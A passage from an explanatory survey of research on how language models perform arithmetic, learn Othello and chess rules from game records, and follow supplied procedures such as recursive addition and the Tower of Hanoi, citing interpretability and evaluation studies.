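Other researchers have looked inside smaller models with public weights and describe what they found quite differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, using patching, which means copying activations from a run on one problem into a run on another and seeing whether the answer changes. In the middle and late layers, where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer,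 or 1.5%, were enough to compute it.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one active neuron responds to differences between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the probability of answers in that range. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. No neuron singles out 158, but many of them each raise its probability a little, which makes it the most likely answer. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems that fit it fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other problems.

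The problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The researchers had expected the model to fail where too few heuristics applied. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) also argue that models learn shortcuts. In multi-digit multiplication, their models quickly learned the first and last digits of the product but struggled with the middle ones, which depend on more of the input.

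Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. In the three models they studied, a weighted combination of these quantities approximates the activations for a number *a* well:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity places numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine pair places them on a circle, with *a* completing one turn every time it increases by T. A line and a circle together make a helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their sum is 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, 36 and 59 are at 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the position of 95.

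Using several circles helps the model distinguish numbers. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so a small error could turn 95 into 94, but they are 36° apart on the circle with period 10. 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, so the line is needed to separate them. Beckmann and Queloz describe the same method in a small network that learned only clock arithmetic and that rotates on several circles at once.

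To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model the wrong first number and then patched in the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the model's internal score for the correct answer by 7.21. Patching in the real activations raised it by 8.34, while patching in a polynomial curve with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. In the model GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that turns the helices for *a* and *b* into the helix for *a + b*, but they suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

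Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found yet another organisation, in which largely separate groups of neurons handle units, tens and hundreds. They had a model compute 347 + 231, which is 578, and replaced the activations of its units group with those from 261 + 512, which is 773. The output was 573, with only the last digit changed. This is surprising because the model reads and writes each of these numbers as a single token, so the tokens don't separate the digits. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of additions when they targeted the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rate was below 34% for all three groups.

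### Whether the descriptions conflict

These accounts of how models add mostly don't conflict. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, on numbers small enough to fit in one token, so they were probably looking at much the same mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues would count a neuron that responds to results leaving a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 as a heuristic, but it could equally be responding to a position on Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with period 5. Baeumel and colleagues examined individual neurons in their digit groups and found one in the units group that responds to even results and one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999. They suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits, though they call this analysis preliminary. Claude's features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" look similar.

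Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Many partial clues, each of which narrows down the answer, can amount to a general method if together they cover every case. Whether they do is a factual question. In these models they nearly do, since Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% of two-digit sums right, although GPT-J got only 80.5%. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they accept that the rotation may be one method among several.

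The descriptions differ more seriously on carrying. Rotation needs no carry, because 36 and 59 add up to 342° on the large circle. Separate digit groups do need a carry or an equivalent. Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the units group provides it. They again started from 347 + 231 = 578 but took the units activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the units group also handled the carry, the output should have moved towards 582. It moved mostly towards 572, so the group changed the last digit but not the tens digit. The information about carries must be somewhere else, although this experiment doesn't show where. An estimate of the whole sum, like the one in Claude, could also explain the result.

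Two other studies found evidence of explicit carry signals. Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, traced carrying to a few attention heads (the parts that bring in information from other tokens) in the middle layers. Each head handled carries of a different length, and because none covered the whole number, long sums came out wrong. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and could read digit sums and carries from its middle layers, though probes alone can't show that the model uses them.

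Most of this work concerns numbers of up to three digits, and a mechanism that works for those may not extend to longer ones. Barman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on addition. Using probes, they could recover the last digit of each number but could barely recover the last digit of the sum. Accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers after changes that improved the representation. They admit that their probes can't fully establish whether the model fails because it represents long numbers badly or because it applies the procedure badly.

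### Replacing the digits with symbols

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, studied models' behaviour rather than their internals. They proposed that if a model follows the rule of addition, its accuracy should never improve as numbers get longer, A + B should give the same answer as B + A, and replacing the ten digits with ten other symbols should make no difference. They tested 12 models on sums of numbers up to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits.

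Replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols had by far the largest effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.81% of sums right with ordinary digits, but no model got more than about 7.5% right with symbols. The models also failed with symbols when adding digits in one position and carrying were tested separately. Further training on ordinary sums raised scores on those sums but usually did little for the symbolic ones. Stating the rules of addition in the prompt lowered accuracy. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule.

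The ability clearly depends on familiar digits, but the models may still follow a rule. The features in Claude respond to numbers ending in 6 and 9, and they can't process a number ending in Y until something translates the Y. A person who adds well would also struggle to add 20-digit numbers in a new code without writing anything down, although most people could manage short ones. So the test shows that the models' procedure, if they have one, is tied to a notation, unlike the rule that people learn.

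The results on the order of the numbers are harder to interpret. Some models with 7 to 8 billion weights got only one of A + B and B + A right in about 20% of 50,000 pairs. But a model that made random mistakes in 5% of its answers would do this in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs, even if the order had no effect. Yan and colleagues therefore also ran each problem ten times and counted only the pairs where the failure was consistent. When the model always chose its most probable token, 8.48% of pairs remained. With some randomness, 0.104% remained. Most of the failures therefore probably occurred because the right and wrong answers had similar probabilities, not because the model consistently treated A + B and B + A differently.

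Many models also failed the first requirement. Their accuracy fell for numbers of 4 to 6 digits, recovered for 8 to 10 digits and fell again for longer numbers. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use tricks that work only for particular lengths, but the way models read long numbers could also explain it.

### Sums of up to a hundred digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Google researchers Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately models add numbers of different lengths. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each of six models for just the sum. Accuracy fell substantially for all six as the numbers grew longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

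Two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the wrong answers. The first is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. For example, shifting the first number in 555555 + 123456 one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. The researchers counted a wrong answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time. The second is a borderline carry, where the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10.

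| Model | Errors that are misalignments or borderline carries | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made carrying errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. Misalignments tended to be the length of a full token, which is three digits for Claude and GPT-4o and one for the Google models. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so a number of any other length ends in a shorter token, which makes the columns harder to line up. A model could therefore apply one procedure at every length and still do better at 9 digits than at 8, which is a good reason to doubt the requirement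 that accuracy never improve with length.

For the carrying errors, Bie and colleagues propose a very simple model. Suppose that a sum contains *n* borderline carries, and that the language model gets each one wrong with probability *p*, regardless of the others. If it makes no other mistakes, the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Around a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them. If the model gets each borderline carry wrong 1% of the time, its chance of getting the whole sum right is 0.99¹⁵, or 86%. With a 5% error rate, the chance is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. A 10-digit sum has only about two borderline columns, so the same 5% error rate gives 0.95², or 90%. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply on long sums even if the error rate per borderline carry stays the same.

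The formula also predicts where the first error should occur. With p = 5%, the model should fail at the first borderline carry 5% of the time, at the second 0.95 × 5% = 4.75% of the time, and so on. Bie and colleagues checked this on sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, excluding other kinds of wrong answer. The results often matched the predictions closely, with the best match for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last borderline carry.

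### A procedure with slips, or no procedure

The misaligned answers are good evidence that the models have some general procedure. Training text is unlikely to contain the sum of two random 60-digit numbers, let alone the sum with one of them shifted. To get the opening digits of that shifted sum right, a model has to add digits correctly in the wrong columns. The carrying errors also suggest a general procedure, because one would expect a roughly constant error rate if a model repeated the same unreliable step many times. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have not found a reliable way to add and fall back on error-prone strategies, but those strategies could still be general.

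However, the models seem to judge whether the digits to the right are large enough to produce a carry, instead of adding from right to left as schools teach. Their errors are concentrated where a column adds up to 9 or 10, which suggests that they misjudge close cases. Someone who adds from right to left and sometimes forgets to carry should forget about as often when a column adds up to 15 as when it adds up to 10.

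Working this way makes sense because models write the answer from left to right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that they look only one column ahead when they choose a digit. In 245 + 357, the hundreds add up to 5 and the tens to 9, so whether the hundreds receive a carry depends on the units, which are beyond that one-column limit. Since 5 + 7 produces a carry, the answer is 602, but a model that guessed wrong would begin its answer with a 5. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports a matching pattern in the activations, which cluster by the digit the model is about to write. Each cluster subdivides by whether a carry comes in, and the errors are concentrated between clusters.

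The two error types don't explain 37.1% of GPT-5's mistakes. Some of the models Bie and colleagues tested are reasoning models, so their errors may arise in their written working rather than in the kind of mechanism researchers have traced in single-token sums. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may have different error rates.

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code. It usually wrote a short Python script to do the addition, and its accuracy was much higher. The remaining errors came from sums where it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

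## The rules of Othello learned from game records

Researchers who study addition have to guess a model's intermediate steps. In a board game, they know that a player needs to keep track of the position on the board. This makes it easier to check whether a network trained only on lists of moves has learned anything about the game.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, along a row, column or diagonal. The player then turns the trapped discs over to their own colour. Suppose C4 is empty, D4 and E4 hold white discs and F4 holds a black one. Black may play at C4 and turn over D4 and E4. If F4 were empty, that line wouldn't make C4 legal.

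An Othello game record lists the squares in order of play but not the colours of the discs. A disc can change colour many times, so a person would have to replay the game to know which moves are legal next. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million such records. The games consisted of random legal moves, and the network never received the rules or saw a board. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

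Memorised games can't explain this. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model only on games that began with three of them. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which take only a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares. A two-layer probe misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. However, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, a more powerful probe might itself be working out the board from information about the moves.

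Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt. They noticed that the network does the same job whichever player is about to move, so they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

Even if a probe can read the board perfectly from the network's activations, the network might not use the board to choose moves. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, which changes the set of legal moves. If the edited board allowed, say, eight moves, they compared the network's eight most probable moves with those eight and counted the wrong and missing ones. Measured against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68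 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, where the network could not have seen the right answers in training. Nanda and colleagues got much the same result by simply adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

Editing the board in a network's activations gives much better evidence than a probe that the network uses the board to choose moves, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) shows. The smallest network in the paper had a single layer and still chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes could read a board from its activations, but editing that board showed that the network wasn't using it to choose moves. In a network with four layers, the edits changed the moves to fit the new board.

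The larger network doesn't rely only on the board either. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Late in a game most empty squares are legal, so the network may have a way to find them that takes less computation. Editing its representation of the board at that stage still changes its predictions, so it probably combines several methods.

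### One rule or many small ones

A person who knows the trapping rule can apply it to any square in any direction, but Othello-GPT seems to handle it more piecemeal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that responds when somebody has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", but it does not help with the same arrangement one line over.

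Singh and colleagues looked for such neurons automatically by fitting short if-then rules to each neuron's activity. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, where much of the computation of legal moves happens, these rules described 913 of 2,048 neurons well. A typical condition is the trapping rule for a single square, direction and distance: the square is empty, its diagonal neighbour is "theirs" and the next square along is "mine".

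The researchers then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 8% of positions where a different pattern did. So the neurons affect the network's moves roughly as their descriptions predict, but the network often doesn't need them. More than half the neurons in the layer have no good description of this kind.

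As with the heuristics for arithmetic, enough of these patterns could add up to a correct method. Othello-GPT can't replay the game move by move as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board this way would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and the network has eight. Still, these patterns aren't quite the rule people learn. Someone who understands trapping could start playing on a ten-by-ten board immediately, while a list of patterns for particular squares wouldn't cover the new ones.

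### Testing whether the structure is right

A high rate of legal moves can be misleading. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board.

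They instead compare longer continuations. Suppose that each column holds only three discs. After the moves 1, 2 there is one disc in the first column, and after 1, 1 there are two. All seven columns are legal next moves in both cases, so checking one move ahead cannot distinguish the two positions. But the continuation 1, 1 is legal only after the opening 1, 2, because after 1, 1 it would put a fourth disc in the first column. One of their measures, distinction recall, is the share of such continuations that a model allows after the opening that makes them legal and rejects after the other. The random program allows them after both and scores 0.

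A second measure, compression, tests whether a model allows the same continuations after different openings that lead to the same position. Playing in column 1 and then column 2, for example, leads to the same position as playing in column 2 and then column 1, because only the height of the columns matters in this game. The random program passes this test because it allows every continuation, so Vafa and colleagues need both measures.

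They applied the measures to Othello-GPT and to a second network that Li and colleagues had trained on games from human championships. They also tried detours, replacing some of each network's moves with random legal ones and checking whether it could finish the game legally. The error rates in the first row are from Li and colleagues:

| | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
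|---|---|---|
| Most probable move is illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction recall (1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Legal games with a 10% chance of a detour at each move | 97% | 5% |

Othello-GPT does very well on these tests, which people who cite this work against it tend to leave out. The championship network does very badly. Its compression score may be a little unfair, because the test counts a move as allowed only if the network gives it a probability above 1%, and a network trained on expert games could put a legal but foolish move above or below that threshold. But the detour test doesn't use a threshold, and the network failed it almost completely. The championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, about 140,000 before the researchers set some aside for testing, so the experts' style of play may not be the only cause of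 its poor results.

Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness in networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. One network produced the true shortest route 97% of the time. When the researchers gave each direction a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the network rated lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%.

A later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board position when they learn something new. The researchers trained the networks further on small sets of examples whose answers depended only on the position, then checked whether they gave the same answer for different games that led to the same board. The transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT, did so 70% of the time, but so did a transformer without the earlier Othello training. The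 networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reproduce the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

This test is demanding, and a network that fails it may still use a representation of the board when it plays. The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT does. But the later result suggests that these networks store only as much of the board as they need to predict moves, rather than a general-purpose picture they can use for other tasks.

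### The board is not the rule

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello as a process that updates a board, together with a constraint on which moves are legal. A network could represent the board accurately and still apply the wrong constraint. Likewise, a model that handles refunds could represent the fact that a customer bought something 45 days ago without using the 30-day limit on refunds. Probes for discs therefore provide evidence about the board state, but testing whether the network uses the rule requires examining what it does with that state.

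In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a player who traps a line of discs turns over only the two at its ends. A network trained on this variant and on standard Othello used nearly the same representation of the board for both, and a vector fitted to one game could change that representation in the other. A small group of components in the middle layers tracked which game was in progress.

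The researchers steered those components in openings that were legal in both games. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game, 48% originally went to standard Othello moves. Steering raised this share to 68% or cut it to 1%. If the same board can serve two sets of rules, finding the board in the network is not the same as finding the rules. Chawla and colleagues located something closer to a switch between rules, and they leave open how the network carries out either set.

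Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules more directly by training probes to tell legal moves from illegal ones, and to distinguish between moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves that would be legal only for the other player. The probes were accurate, but their accuracy doesn't show whether the network reaches a label such as "illegal" through one general procedure or through hundreds of local patterns. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

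*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a chess network that receives the full position at every turn, so it doesn't need to track the board. Its training data excluded all positions with extra pieces, such as a third white queen. On boards with such extra pieces, it still chose a legal move 97.2% of the time. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it chose a legal move 90.2% of the time, although only 2% of its moves were the first choice of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The network mostly followed the rules even where it played badly, which is decent evidence that it learned how pieces move in general.

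*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) studied 24 chess networks that see only the list of moves. Those with the most training data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. The researchers then had the networks play against a program that always picked the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The program succeeded 97% of the time against a network trained on 10 million random games. It succeeded much less often against a network trained on 16 million human games, but its success rate rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves.

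The two studies are only weak evidence that applying the rules is easy and tracking the board is hard, since Balogh and Jelasity were looking for failures and Mészáros and colleagues weren't. Another of Balogh and Jelasity's results is evidence against that conclusion. They used a second program designed to cause errors in the board probe, and examined the illegal moves that the network trained on 10 million random games made in response. Only 14% of those moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. The rest were illegal even on that board. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board they read has no causal role in most of their networks. However, they read it from the final layer, and a network might have used the board in an earlier one.

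The two sides of the dispute over Othello are now fairly easy to reconcile. Networks trained on random games use an internal board, but they also seem to judge whether moves are legal largely through local patterns, and a network can do both. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) followed up on the internal-board finding with several other language models. The evidence that networks have learned the rules correctly is much weaker for those trained on human games.

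The networks that play Othello and chess are all small, and each learned only one game or a pair of variants, in most cases from millions of examples that never broke the rules. Ordinary text contains many rules, along with exceptions and mistakes, so results from Othello may not carry over to a model trained on such text. Othello-GPT also can't give a reason for a move, true or false, because its entire vocabulary is the names of 60 squares.

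## Procedures spelled out in the prompt

Othello-GPT had to learn the rules of Othello from records of games. A prompt can state a rule outright, so failure to discover the rule can't explain the model's mistakes. Researchers can also ask the model to write out every step, and they can then check whether those steps lead to its answer.

### Adding by a supplied procedure

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher gave models a complete procedure for adding two whole numbers. A and B are the parts of the two numbers still to add, C is the carry, and O is the string of answer digits found so far. Each call of the procedure adds C to the last digits of A and B, puts the last digit of the result at the front of O, and keeps any 1 left over as the new C. It then deletes the last digits of A and B and calls itself on the new values.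 Once A and B are both 0, O is the answer, with a 1 in front if C is 1. For Kripke's sum, 68 + 57, the procedure runs like this:

| Call | A | B | C | O | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 57 | 0 | (empty) | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 | No digits remain, so put the 1 in front: 125 |

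The models had to write down all four values at every call and then give the sum. Barman and colleagues set 100 problems at each of seven lengths from 5 to 35 digits. The best model, Qwen3-32B, got 90% of sums right at 5 digits and 39% at 35. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero, and the smaller models were below 5% by 25 digits.

The written steps were much less accurate than the sums. At five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with a correct record of the procedure. (An appendix seems to say that even looser scoring finds no correct record, which is hard to reconcile with the 24, but the conclusion is much the same either way.) On 55,900 + 40,560, the model shortened A and B correctly at every call, but it put a 0 at the front of O each time, missed the carry from 9 + 5, and then added an unnecessary call with a carry of 1. Its record therefore leads to 100,000, but it gave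 the right sum, 96,460, on the answer line.

This was typical. Across 1,000 problems of up to 50 digits, Qwen3-32B shortened the numbers correctly in more than 99.9% of calls. It got the new answer digit right in only 14.2% of calls. It got the new carry right in 49.4%, about as often as if it had always written the same value. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own record. The other 566 must have been produced another way, presumably by the model's ordinary way of adding. The record is therefore as misleading about where the answer came from as a justification added afterwards would be, even though the model wrote it before the answer.

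Writing the record may still have helped Qwen3-32B, which did better with the procedure than without it from 20 digits on. At 35 digits it got 39% right, compared with 26% when it gave only the sum and 14% when it planned its own steps. Perhaps writing out the shortened numbers helped it line up the columns, though nobody tested this. The other models were almost always less accurate with the procedure than with the better of the two alternatives.

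Barman and colleagues prompted only open models from 2024 and 2025, and they switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so that model could not work out a step before writing it down. The results are good evidence about those models in that setting, but fairly weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Criteria and formulas

Barman and colleagues also wrote 500 yes-or-no geometry questions and stated the criterion in each one. For example, a point lies on the unit sphere if x² + y² + z² = 1. The point (−2/7, −6/35, −33/35) does, because the squares add up to (100 + 36 + 1,089)/1,225 = 1. The models had to show their calculation, and the researchers checked the working behind every correct answer:

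| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound working |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 37.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 57.4% | 17.6% |

OLMo scored nearly as well as Qwen3-32B on answers alone, but half the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score about 50%. When Qwen3-32B was right, it had almost always applied the criterion. The researchers then varied the number of coordinates from 4 to 4,096 but kept the criterion the same. When they counted only answers with sound working, Llama-3.1-70B's score apparently fell from 95% to 55%, and OLMo's fell from 55% to 5%. OLMo's yes-or-no answers stayed 50% right throughout, so they did not show the decline. There were only 20 questions at each size.

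In another experiment, models had to form a rule before applying it. The researchers paired 214 school word problems with new ones that have the same structure. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model should represent these quantities with the letters a, b, c and d and write (a − b − c) × d. It then has to apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

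Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B got 91.6% and 90.2% of the new problems right when they solved them directly, and 86.9% and 72.0% when they used their own formulas. When the largest quantity had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B fell to 43.5%. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time. Most of this is probably bad arithmetic rather than a failure to apply a known rule. Qwen3-32B scored only 45.3% when it got the same 13-digit quantities with their letters and no formula, so using the formula wasn't what made the problems hard.

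Qwen3-8B gave the right number on 90.0% of 190 simpler problems and the right formula on 64.7%. The real gap is smaller, because the scoring counted equivalent formulas as wrong if they were written differently from the expected one. Some of the smallest models did better on formulas than on numbers when the prompt included five worked examples.

Writing out the steps sometimes clearly improves a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.6% of single calculations right, but only 27.5% of answers when it had to chain up to five calculations and write just the final result. When it also wrote down the intermediate results of the same numbered steps, it got 97.2% right. The recursive addition required far more steps than this task, and a notation that models have probably seen much less often.

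Training a model on the steps of a procedure helps it handle longer inputs, but it still fails when they get long enough. Barman and colleagues trained small networks to check whether every number in a list is positive, using lists of up to 40 numbers. Networks trained on a written record of each step handled longer lists than networks trained only on answers, but both failed as the lists grew. Similarly, the column markers that helped a small model with longer sums raised its score from zero to 72.85% on sums one or two digits beyond its training range, but only to 34.2% on sums three or four digits beyond it.

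### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about supplied procedures concerns a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure works for any number of disks. It moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the n − 1 disks on top of it, and it moves each smaller stack in the same way. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length without making any single move harder.

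In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on this puzzle and three others. Claude solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks and solved almost nothing with more. Near that point they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit.

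The researchers then put the solution procedure in the prompt. Accuracy didn't improve, and the models failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps, since carrying out a procedure should take much less work than finding one. A simpler explanation is that the models already knew this famous procedure, so the prompt added nothing new. The researchers replied by repeating the trial with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of counters swap places, and the procedure didn't help there either.

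Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the design of the experiments. One puzzle, which involved getting pairs of people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The models had therefore scored zero on cases that could not be solved. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version, but most models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

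Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room or had decided to stop. In a replication of the Hanoi test, one model broke off, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But at about ten tokens per move, a complete solution for 12 disks would fit in the 64,000 tokens available, and the models failed with far fewer disks. Lawsen acknowledged this in a revision and put more weight on models choosing to stop early. That can't be the main explanation either, because the models made illegal or wrong moves long before the end. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports this conclusion. It allowed 30,000 tokens for the puzzle, and no answer reached the limit.

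Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Several wrote correct programs, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that they could state the procedure, but not that they could carry it out. Textbooks print the program so often that a model could write it from memory.

### Slips, and steps that always go wrong

Occasional slips would be enough to make a model's accuracy collapse on larger puzzles, as with carries in long sums. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle with five disks 73% of the time (0.99³¹), with eight disks 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵) and with ten disks almost never. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test in which models had to give the opening moves for ten disks with scrambled labels, so that memorised solutions wouldn't help. Accuracy fell with the number of moves, roughly as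 it would if small random errors were accumulating.

A sudden fall in accuracy on harder puzzles is weak evidence that a model relies on heuristics, though it is commonly read that way. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy often fell by more than half past some level of difficulty. They take a sudden fall as a sign of heuristics because they expect a real algorithm to degrade gradually. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi raises the accuracy per move to the power of the number of moves, which gives a sudden fall for any procedure with a small error rate.

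A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results very well, however. A model that solved five disks 95% of the time would, at the same error rate per move, solve eight disks 66% of the time, and it would rarely make a mistake in the first 40 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve 10 disks, so the moves were no harder. Luck may account for part of the difference, but a model that followed the procedure should have done about equally well at the start of both.

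The error rate can rise partly because models react to their own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning, but even the best of seven models made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs, and its error rate per turn kept growing. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with wrong ones, the models made more mistakes at turn 100, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total.

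Anyone applying the rule needs only the latest total and the next number, so earlier mistakes shouldn't matter. The models seem to have made more mistakes partly because they were continuing a transcript that already contained some. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on didn't show the effect. Reasoning models also managed much longer sums in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues found that, with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet up to 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 120.

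Such differences between models can come from small changes in reliability. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model has an even chance of completing

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

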